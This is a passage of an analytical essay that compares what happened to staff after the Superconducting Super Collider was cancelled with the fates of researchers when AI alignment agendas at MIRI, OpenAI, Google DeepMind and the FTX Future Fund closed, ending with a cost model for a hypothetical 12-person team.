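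Losing colleagues can also harm researchers' work. Borjas and Doran describe earlier studies in which researchers became less productive after a star co-author died, and doctoral students in Germany suffered when eminent supervisors left during the Nazi era. The supervisors' other colleagues did not suffer in the same way, so the damage seems to depend on how closely people had worked together. If so, the groups that moved to ATLAS or CMS intact kept close working relationships that the laboratory's staff lost by leaving one by one.

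### What a short gap in funding does

The cost to a field depends partly on how quickly people leave when money stops. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied biomedical laboratories with a type of National Institutes of Health grant that lasts four or five years. Laboratory heads can apply to renew it, but even when they succeed the new money may arrive late. The study covered only successful renewals between 2005 and 2018, and more than a fifth of them had a funding gap of over 30 days.

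They linked these grants to university payrolls and tax records, then compared staff whose laboratories had a funding gap with staff whose money arrived on time. In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40% increase that lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs. About half of the people who stopped working in the country because of a gap seem to have left it, and they became 90% less likely to publish in any given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding continued.

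The funding gaps did not affect the jobs of faculty members or of anyone in laboratories with more than one such grant. Gaps of over 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Universities and laboratory heads apparently could not cover even a few weeks of salaries, and the people had left by the time the money came. One laboratory head said a technician had already started another job when the renewal arrived.

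The SSC's users divided in much the same way. Harvard's professors kept working, while Dunlea, whose pay came from a single project, left physics within four months. The United States took more than four years to agree to join the LHC. Some money for LHC work came before that, but evidence from biomedicine suggests many of the people at risk would have left in the first few months anyway.

Tham and colleagues studied biomedical laboratories that faced a brief delay while their field was still hiring. The SSC's physicists lost their project in a field that was not hiring, so the damage to those who depended on SSC money was probably greater.

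### What a small grant did for Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, government funding for science almost stopped. Many leading scientists went abroad and thousands of others left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 31% in Russian industry and 35% in higher education. The Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, lost only 6.5%, but many of its scientists were earning almost nothing.

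In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million on scientists in the former Soviet Union. The first programme gave individual researchers $500 in cash, which Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, estimates was about a year's salary. To move quickly, the organisers used a simple rule instead of a long review. Applicants needed three papers in leading journals since 1988, a personal income of no more than $1,000 in 1992, and no more than three months of work abroad that year. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, though nobody checked. The money arrived within four months of the announcement.

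The rule also made it possible to measure the grants' effects. A physicist who published the first of three papers in 1988 qualified, while one of about the same age who published the first of three in 1987 did not. Two such physicists were probably very similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant. Ganguli found that the $500 more than doubled publications among scientists close to the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version, counts more than 28,000 recipients and reports that the effects were long-lasting.

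The lasting effects of a single payment are surprising, since it did not change anyone's later salary. Ganguli suggests that it may have helped people get through the worst period and stay in touch with other researchers. They may also have taken it as a sign that more money would follow. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant would make it possible to "survive at least during a year in science".

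The grant did most to keep people in science outside Moscow, where other jobs and funding were scarcer. In Moscow it seems to have discouraged emigration instead. A second programme gave the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists $1,000 per team. It also raised the leaders' output, but may have helped them emigrate by keeping up the publication records that foreign employers wanted to see.

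These results apply to scientists near the cut-off, who had published about three papers in six years, and may not hold for the most productive ones. Ganguli could count only papers in the journals her database covered.

### Could severance have done the same?

The SSC's severance package was 60 times as large as a $500 Soros grant, but it covered only about five months' pay, while the grant covered a year's. At the laboratory's average cost per employee, a year's pay for all 190 physicists would have come to roughly $13 million, or somewhat more because physicists earned above the average. The 26,000 Soros grants also cost $13 million in total. The Energy Department turned out to have enough spare money, but because severance was legally capped, Congress would have had to approve a different kind of payment.

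More money alone might not have kept many people in physics. Severance came with no research conditions, so staff could spend it on moving house, retraining or living costs. That was fair to people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own and useful to those who wanted to leave, but it gave no one a reason to stay in the field.

The Soviet scientists also still had institutes to work in, which were short of supplies and sometimes of water but gave them desks, colleagues and unfinished projects. The SSC's physicists were losing their laboratory, so a research grant would have helped them only if another institution had taken them in. This was possible for detector physicists. American groups were already organising in April 1994 to join CMS, and they could have accepted a physicist who arrived with a year's salary more easily than one they had to pay. University groups with limited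 budgets might have taken some of the people who instead went into computing or finance.

Theorists would have been even easier to place, because they needed little more than an office. Accelerator physicists needed machines, and a year's pay would not have been enough for many of them. The LHC accelerator money did not come until the end of 1997. Keeping the 100-person core team that the National Research Council panel proposed would have cost $80 million to $120 million over four years. That would have been far more than a year's pay for the physicists, partly because it included support staff and the upkeep of equipment.

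Jobs outside research were also more attractive in the United States. A physicist in Dallas could earn a good living in one. Some scientists in Moscow could too, but few in the provinces could. If American physicists had responded like the Muscovites, a year's pay would have persuaded fewer of them to stay in science than Ganguli's overall result suggests. It might have mattered more to those who wanted to stay but had run out of time, such as the physicists still unemployed in December 1994.

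One year's pay could not create permanent posts either. The Soviet grants worked partly because some recipients found other money when the year ended, including from later Soros programmes. Anyone who reached 1995 on a grant would still have faced the same competition for jobs. Private funding for this kind of adjustment was also hard to find. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, had already asked 54 foundations to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American universities, and all 54 refused.

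## Where did people go when alignment research agendas were closed?

Some alignment researchers train AI models to follow instructions and then look for ways to make them misbehave. Others study what happens inside a model while it works out an answer, or use mathematics to study how any very capable system would behave. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a problem that worries many of them: the main training methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people will not be able to reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. Researchers have not agreed on a solution, so they work on competing research agendas, each built around one approach that may not work.

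Some alignment research agendas have closed, though none employed anywhere near as many people as the SSC. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit formerly based in Berkeley, California, that has worked on alignment since about 2003. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and the FTX Future Fund (a charity that funded research) add one case each.

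| What happened | Case | People | Reason | Notice or help | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda dropped | MIRI's 2017 programme, given up in 2020 | Part of a research team of about 20 | Leaders lost hope in it | No terms published | Some left, others changed project |
| Agenda dropped | Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, 2025 | One team | Disappointing tests | Jobs continued | Other methods, same team |
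| Team dissolved | OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | About 25 | Both leaders resigned | Jobs continued | Other OpenAI teams |
| Team dissolved | MIRI's Agent Foundations team, June 2024 | Not published | Leaders doubted it would produce results in time | Months of discussion | Independent research |
| Team dissolved | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, early 2026 | Seven | "Routine reorganisation" | Jobs continued | Other OpenAI teams |
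| Disputed | OpenAI's Preparedness team, July 2026 | Not published | Streamlining | Jobs apparently continued | Existing OpenAI teams |
| Funder lost | FTX Future Fund, November 2022 | Not published | Bankruptcy | Another funder invited applications | No count |

### MIRI's secret programme

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the system's errors. The method works very well, but developers don't understand the resulting system's reasoning. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI, so that people could follow its thinking. In its *2018 Update* (2018), the institute invited software engineers to join and explained why it would keep much of the work private.

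In December 2019, MIRI expected its research team to reach 20 by February, after adding nine people in a little over two years, and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019). Much of the work was in Haskell, a programming language that appeals to mathematically minded programmers but is used by relatively few companies. Two of the latest recruits had worked at both Google and OpenAI. Nate Soares, the executive director, reported slower progress than he had expected but thought the programme was on a productive track.

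A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought that other people might soon build very powerful AI, so a slow project was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

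Money was not the reason. MIRI received about $6.4 million that year and spent a little over $7.4 million, and it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Salaries made up most of its costs, so it apparently did not expect most of its staff to leave.

Some of the programme's staff tried to rescue it, some began different experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from work that suited them. MIRI gave no numbers or names. The engineers who left probably had both kinds of skill that Lazear's model describes. Few employers would pay for experience of MIRI's particular theory, but many would pay for a good programmer who had worked at Google. The engineers were also at a disadvantage because they could not show a new employer much of their work.

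A few people's later careers are public. Buck Shlegeris, who helped run MIRI's recruitment workshops, co-founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Evan Hubinger, one of the 2019 recruits, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2023 to work on alignment. His published research was mostly on other approaches, so his move probably had little to do with the failed programme. In an early 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it often suggested Redwood to researchers and engineers who did not fit its own unusual work. MIRI was describing applicants in general, though the advice may have helped some former staff too.

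### The end of MIRI's mathematical work

MIRI also had an older programme, agent foundations, its main focus from 2013. It uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. After 2020 MIRI kept supporting the team on a smaller scale, without trying to expand it. In 2023 MIRI decided that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and put its main effort into persuading governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people.

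Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed. She argued in a note added to the strategy update that research was what the institute did best in the longer run. She wanted it to do more experimental work and to use its experience in agent foundations to help regulators set safety standards. That would have been a way to give its mathematicians new work without their leaving.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial administration but raised its own money, and decided against both. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. By December, MIRI was concentrating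 on hiring and training new staff, mainly for communications and policy work (MIRI, 2024).

*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) is the best first-hand account of losing a job this way. Abram Demski wrote it a little over a month after his job ended. The team had known for some time that it might close, and taking part in the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had since been applying for grants and looking for jobs, but had not yet found any funding.

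He did not plan to change subjects. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. His main question was when a system that can modify itself will preserve its safe properties, which depends on when one intelligent system can justifiably trust another. This work takes no equipment, so he could continue without an employer for as long as he could pay his rent.

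Demski set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge money each month. The top level was initially $50, and one reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of people paying that much to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and somebody soon took it. Demski hoped that direct payments would free him from regularly justifying his work in grant applications, but he did not expect them to become his main income.

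Others tried to find somewhere else for the team to work. One supporter commented under the newsletter that he had drafted an open letter against the closure, but changed his mind after talking to the team because he now thought they would do better in their own organisation than in one whose leaders had no hope for their work. He had spent several weeks looking for a charity that could receive grants on their behalf, and expected this to work for most of them, though they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The team therefore seems to have reached its last day at MIRI without a new institution to join.

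Some funding for this kind of mathematics remained. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of MIRI in 2019 and 2020, works on a mathematical theory of how agents learn. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit, reports that her work has funding until about the end of 2027, partly from ARIA, a British government research agency. She is one person and had an established programme, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the team.

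### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. To check that this system was trustworthy, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate it, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train badly behaved models to see whether the tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Members of the previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company joined them.

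OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. One said the team was never told how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. Most said the trouble became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, but one said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning.

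Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team had lasted ten months. OpenAI said it was building the team's work into its other research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, which suggests that OpenAI was also changing its approach to the problem.

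Nobody on the team lost their salary at that point, but many people who worked on safety at OpenAI left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and that only about 16 remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up", but also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

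Kokotajlo's figures imply that nearly half the group left in less than eight months, but they don't show how many left because the team closed. The group of 30 included people from other teams, and some members, including Kokotajlo, resigned before the closure. He was also a critic of the company and based the figures on his own knowledge of former colleagues.

The best-known leavers mostly stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (Miao, 2026), a Chinese article on the AI companies' safety teams, reports that he set up an alignment team there to work on the same problem. His agenda therefore moved with him, much as SDC's silicon detector work moved to ATLAS with the Berkeley group. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Schulman also went to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but left after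 about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief.

### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, four months after it dissolved Superalignment. Despite the similar name, the new team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its seven employees. The company called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Business Today's *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as chief futurist* (2026). The closure is only partly comparable to cancelling a research agenda, because much of the team's work was explaining the mission.

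Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, studying how AI would affect the world. He had left the company by mid-August, about six months later. A transfer is therefore a poor record of where someone ended up, since a count of destinations in February would have listed Achiam as staying at OpenAI.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the same time. Miao counts him as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. Of those who left earlier, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler had gone to nonprofit work on AI safety, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded a team that set rules for how models behave, had joined Anthropic's alignment team. Like Leike, these three left the company but kept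 working on AI safety. All of these people were senior enough for journalists to follow their moves.

The most confusing case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that, according to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are separately responsible for subjects such as biological risk and computer security. The team had probably closed as a group working together on one problem, but its work continued and nobody appears to have lost a job.

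Several safety leaders left OpenAI that summer, at the same time as many other executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes one person who saw the wider wave of departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Brockman presented it as a change in the company's focus. Neither explanation gives much information about the researchers who worked for the safety leaders.

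### A method that failed and a funder that went bankrupt

Google DeepMind scaled back an agenda with much less disruption. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, programs that try to break a model's internal activity into many separate features that a person might be able to name, such as "this text is about dogs". In 2025 the team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests. A much simpler method, which looks for a single direction in the model's internal activity, worked better. The team published the results, said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, and moved on to other ways of studying models.

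The researchers had made the decision themselves, and their employer still wanted interpretability research. They also lost little by changing method, because they could still use what they knew about running experiments on language models. A MIRI engineer in 2020 who had spent three years on an alternative to gradient descent could use much less of what they had learned on their next project, even if they stayed at MIRI.

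The FTX Future Fund is the closest case to a funder vanishing. It used money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and supported alignment research among many other causes. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients also worried that the bankruptcy lawyers would ask for money back.

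Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of alignment research, invited applications from people who had lost grants. The SSC's physicists never had this kind of bridge funding. It was possible because a second funder already knew the field and could act without a vote in Congress. Applicants could still be turned down, though, and no public list shows how many alignment researchers lost Future Fund money, how many found a replacement, or how many gave up and took other work.

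Two of the fund's staff joined AI companies, Avital Balwit at Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Their job had been to choose grants, not to do the research, so their moves are weak evidence of where the grant holders went.

### Who counts as displaced

Aschenbrenner also lost his next job, but not because an agenda closed. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, before it dissolved Superalignment, according to *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models*. Izmailov had already moved to a different team. Aschenbrenner later started an investment firm, but he is not an example of a cancelled agenda leading an alignment researcher into finance, just as Blyth's roommates were not former SSC staff.

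The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 were also not displaced in the way the SSC's staff were. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they dispute its account. Whoever is right, the dispute was about their conduct.

By that standard, hardly any alignment researchers are publicly known to have been displaced. The three cases of known size involved at most 52 people, about a quarter of the number of physicists at the SSC Laboratory, and most of them kept a job with the same employer. The people who clearly lost their jobs when an agenda ended were an unknown number of MIRI staff in 2020 and MIRI's Agent Foundations team. Only Demski has described in any detail what happened next, and he wrote about a month afterward.

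Departures that people announce are a biased sample. Leike and Schulman were well known before they left, so reporters covered their new jobs and employers competed to hire them. A junior engineer who moved from Superalignment to a product team, or left for an ordinary software company, would not have made the news. No one knows how many safety researchers OpenAI would have lost in 2024 without a closure, since people often change jobs in a fast-growing industry. Without that comparison, Kokotajlo's figure does not measure the effect of dissolving a team.

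Leavers also had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company or acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign forfeited equity they had already earned, and OpenAI could take it back from anyone who signed and then broke the agreement. After Vox reported these terms, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never enforced them, and that it would change the paperwork. Most people who left before then had not publicly explained why, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity.

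## Which lessons carry over to a cancelled alignment agenda?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the SSC's staff and alignment researchers. The nearest thing is *Building big science from the bottom up*, an Alignment Forum post about how AI safety might organise large projects. It cites the physicists who opposed the SSC because they feared for their own fields' budgets. Any lesson about staff is therefore an inference from one physics project, studies of other scientists and a few small closures. Several lessons look plausible, but not all of them apply to alignment.

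### Does outside demand matter more than the closure?

The SSC evidence suggests that what happened to people depended more on the job market than on the vote to cancel. Physics jobs were already scarce in 1993, and the cancellation made the shortage only somewhat worse. Newsweek's *No PhDs Need Apply* reported that universities were making only one permanent appointment for every three professors who retired. Dave Lambert, the SSC computer scientist, was looking for work in a much better market and had a new job before the first layoffs.

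The market for AI skills in late 2026 looks more like Lambert's. Business Quarter's *Specialist AI skills stretch recruitment budgets* (2026) reports a survey by the recruiter Robert Half, in which 46% of British technology hiring managers were offering more than they had planned. Davies's *Elite quant finance students are on $800k* reports that new machine learning PhDs can ask trading firms for as much as $800,000 in their first year. These firms are also building their own AI laboratories and paying for academic research, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. An alignment researcher who can train and test language models would probably find work within weeks.

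Demand for a person's skills is different from demand for their research, though. In 1994 banks wanted physicists' mathematics, but hardly anyone was hiring for particle physics. Alignment researchers do have employers who want the research itself. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of the 446 past fellows of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, work directly in AI safety or security. *Our Series B* announces a $150 million investment in Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. Universities are another possible employer, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" there in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

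None of these figures describes people who had just lost an agenda, and MATS has an interest in reporting good results. Demand is also uneven. Goodfire's money would do little to help a mathematician like Abram Demski, who had found no funding a month after leaving MIRI. The lesson holds, but the relevant job market is the one for people who worked on the cancelled agenda.

### Can another project take the whole team?

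After the vote, detector groups stayed in physics largely by moving together. Boston University (1998) quotes one of its physicists, Sulak, saying that without the SSC his colleagues would "take our investments and move them to Geneva". He particularly meant the software they had developed for working with collaborators abroad. Moving as a group also helped small departments. Bencks's *Coming Full Circle at the Large Hadron Collider* quotes James Bensinger of Brandeis saying that his group was "by far the smallest" of the major groups when it joined ATLAS. It joined with four larger neighbours from the Boston Muon Consortium.

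An earlier cancellation shows how much a ready successor helps. Brookhaven National Laboratory's ISABELLE collider, abandoned in 1983, had trouble with its superconducting magnets. Its engineers eventually solved the problem, and every later collider except Fermilab's has used their design, according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018). Physics Today reported that President Reagan's science adviser had offered to support a far more powerful machine, which became the SSC, if the field's advisory panel recommended cancelling ISABELLE. When the SSC was itself cancelled in 1993, nobody offered a replacement, and the United States took four years to sign an agreement with CERN.

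Alignment teams have more possible hosts than detector groups did, and those hosts don't have to build a collider tunnel first. But universities kept paying most of the physicists while they looked for a new experiment. An alignment team usually has a single employer, so all its salaries can stop on the same day, as they did for the SSC Laboratory's staff. MIRI's Agent Foundations team still had no new institution on its last day.

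Individuals have moved more easily than teams. Jan Leike took the Superalignment agenda from OpenAI to Anthropic. MATS's short profile *Lee Sharkey* describes a researcher who worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, co-founded Apollo Research, and now leads a team at Goodfire that is developing different methods. The profile does not mention any colleagues moving with him.

Strong demand for researchers may even make it harder to keep a team together, because each member can accept a separate offer while the leader is still negotiating. Teams that leave AI companies also lose access to resources there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models, more computing power and better information among the advantages of working at one. Unlike Sulak's colleagues, who could take their software to Geneva, researchers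 leaving OpenAI could not take its unreleased models. An alignment team could still move as a group, but someone would have to arrange the move before the salaries stop.

### Does know-how scatter within months?

The National Research Council panel was right that the chance to keep a core team at the SSC would last only a few months, but it is less clear that such a team would have changed the outcome. Physics Today reported that the Energy Department reviewed nine proposals for reusing the site in autumn 1994 and noted that there was no money or infrastructure for any of them. The team could have kept the magnets usable, but that would have helped only if someone had a use for them.

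An alignment agenda has no refrigerated equipment to maintain, and its know-how consists of code, trained models, experimental results and people's memories of what they tried. Knowledge of what failed is the easiest to lose, because researchers publish failures less often and MIRI kept much of its 2017 programme private. The lesson that staff leave quickly probably does carry over. Biomedical laboratories permanently lost staff after funding gaps of little more than 30 days, and AI researchers have better outside offers than laboratory technicians do.

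How long to keep a core team should depend on why the agenda closed. If the funder went bankrupt, a few people who know the work could restart it when new money arrives, so keeping them for a year might be worthwhile. If the method failed, as sparse autoencoders did in Google DeepMind's tests, other researchers mainly need a full account of what went wrong, which two people could probably write in a few months.

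### What can severance do?

The SSC's severance package made leaving easier but gave nobody a reason to stay in physics, whereas the Soros grants paid Soviet scientists to continue their research. Severance is even less likely to keep alignment researchers in the field, because few of them would need it to live on when they could take a job at an AI company. According to one comment under Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic offers mid-level researchers and engineers about $550,000 a year. That is roughly $127,000 for 12 weeks, while MATS pays its fellows $15,000 for the same period.

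Some people accept the lower pay because MATS also gives them a mentor, housing, $12,000 of computing and the chance of a longer post. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. An organisation closing an agenda could offer its experienced staff a similar package, with more pay, at another institution. This would give them both a place to do the research and money to live on, which the SSC's physicists lacked.

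### Do researchers need help explaining their skills?

Most alignment researchers would not have Jim Dunlea's trouble getting employers to understand their work. A hiring manager at an AI company knows what it means to train a language model or run an experiment on one, and can often read the applicant's code.

It remains a problem for people who work on mathematical theory, and for anyone whose best work is secret. Former company staff may also face a difficulty that physicists did not. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone from an AI company, especially if they still own its shares. These applicants would need help with confidentiality agreements and selling shares more than with rewriting CVs. The charity already offers free individual advice, which the SSC's users never had.

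### One machine and many funders

The SSC's physicists depended on a single machine and on Congress to fund it. Most alignment research can run on rented computers, and MATS's computing allowance works out at $1,000 a week for each fellow, though some agendas need far more computing, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Charities, AI companies, government agencies and investors all pay for alignment work, so no single vote could end the whole field, and a researcher who loses one funder can apply to another.

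These funders are less independent of each other than they look, because many of them depend on the value of AI companies. An Anthropic employee commenting on Carlsmith's essay wrote that the company matches early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Some of that money is likely to reach alignment research, and the amount will rise and fall with the share price. Goodfire's investors are also betting on AI.

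AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Hiring has stayed strong, but a deeper fall could reduce donations, investment and recruitment at once. Several agendas might then close at the same time, and their staff would compete for a shrinking number of posts. That would be much closer to what physicists faced in 1994 than anything alignment researchers have experienced so far. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, another large funder was able to help.

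AI systems are also doing more of the research themselves. Many physicists avoided long unemployment when they left their field because they could program, and alignment researchers rely on programming in the same way. It may protect them less if companies need fewer people to write code and run experiments. But a small team that can hand much of its work to AI might be able to continue an agenda that once needed a dozen people.

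### When the new job may work against the old one

A physicist who joined a bank stopped helping physics but did not hold it back. An alignment researcher's skills, however, are worth most to the companies building more capable AI. If more capable AI is dangerous until someone learns to control it, a researcher who helps build it may add to the risk they had been trying to reduce.

80,000 Hours argues in its guide, updated in August 2024, that the leading companies are trying to build very powerful, general AI and that competition pushes them to move fast. On this view, almost every job at such a company, including marketing, speeds up that work and leaves less time to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours therefore advises against work that mainly speeds up progress, but treats jobs in safety research, security and policy as possible exceptions.

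The two kinds of work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique. It also made models more useful, which probably sped up the whole industry. The guide treats work done after a model's first stage of training as less concerning than making models larger. That distinction has weakened since 2024, because much of the improvement in companies' models now comes from the later stages.

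A common reply is that someone else would take the job anyway. This was a good argument about quants, but 80,000 Hours thinks it is weaker for AI companies. The companies chose the applicant because they expected better work than from the next candidate, and their high pay suggests that they cannot find enough people, so an extra recruit probably means more work gets done.

Carlsmith argues for working inside a leading AI company. He left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character and principles its Claude models should have. He argues that such a company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, producing credible evidence of it, and supporting regulation. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it. He also argues that a safety researcher can do good at a company that is harmful overall, so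 he doesn't decide whether to work at one on its record alone.

Carlsmith concedes much to his critics. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for preventing it. He accepts that too many safety researchers may already work at Anthropic, that colleagues may change his views for bad reasons, and that owning shares gives staff a reason not to slow the company down. One reader argued that anyone judging whether Claude is safe should not lose money if they conclude it isn't. Carlsmith replied that he would accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering.

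His essay mainly defends safety work inside AI companies. Some people in the field go further and defend jobs on the teams that make models more capable. They argue that a worried employee takes a job that would otherwise go to an unworried one, hears about developments that safety staff may not, and can change colleagues' minds. But the employee's own views can also shift under colleagues' influence. 80,000 Hours considers influence over a company's culture a bonus but a poor main reason for joining.

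The disagreement depends on how much of the work would have happened without the new recruit, and how much influence that person gains. The more a recruit does beyond what a replacement would have done, the more influence they need to make up for it, so someone whose post would otherwise have stayed empty needs much more than someone who was easily replaced. Nobody has measured either quantity, but the case for joining a lab is clearly stronger for a safety post than for one meant to make models more capable.

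No one knows how often displaced researchers make such a move. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three people who had completed MATS before the winter of 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and those who had left alignment may have been less likely to reply. The three had also not necessarily lost a job.

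### Twelve researchers and three plans

The comparison below assumes that a nonprofit cancels an alignment agenda with 12 researchers. The nonprofit could pay them severance and let them go, try to move the whole group to another institution, or keep three of them for a year.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of employing a researcher | $20,000 a month | Guess |
| Computing for each researcher | $1,000 a week | MATS's allowance |
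| Severance | Five months' pay | The SSC's average |
| Still in alignment a year after severance | 60% | Midway between the SSC physicists still in their field (40%) and MATS's alumni (80%) |
| Time needed to find a host | Three months | Guess; the Berkeley group's move to ATLAS took over a year |
| Chance of finding a host | 50% | Guess |
| Still in alignment a year after a group transfer | 10 of the 12 | Guess |
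| Core staff who stay for the full year | All three | Guess |

Severance for everyone costs 12 × 5 × $20,000 = $1.2 million. Paying all 12 people for three months while looking for a host costs $876,000, of which $720,000 is salaries and $156,000 is computing. If no host appears, the nonprofit still owes the severance. Keeping three people for a year also costs $876,000, because it buys the same 36 months of work. All 12 researchers still eventually receive severance under that option.

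| Plan | Cost to the nonprofit | Researchers still in alignment after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Severance only | $1.2 million | 7 |
| Group transfer, host found | $0.9 million | 10 |
| Group transfer, no host found | $2.1 million | 7 |
| Core of three | $2.1 million | 8, falling to 7 after the core's funding ends |

With an even chance of success, trying to transfer the group costs $1.5 million on average and keeps between eight and nine people in the field. If the chance of finding a host were above about 73%, the attempt would cost less on average than paying severance immediately. If the transfer succeeded, the host would need about $2.9 million a year for its ten new researchers. Seven people would stay in alignment and need salaries even without a transfer, so the extra cost to the field is closer to $0.8 million a year.

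Keeping a core of three researchers does almost nothing for retention, because they face the same job market a year later. It is useful because they can tidy up the code, write down what failed and make it possible to restart the work. If AI systems could do most of the programming and experiments, the three might keep a smaller version of the agenda going, though their computing would probably cost far more than $1,000 a week each.

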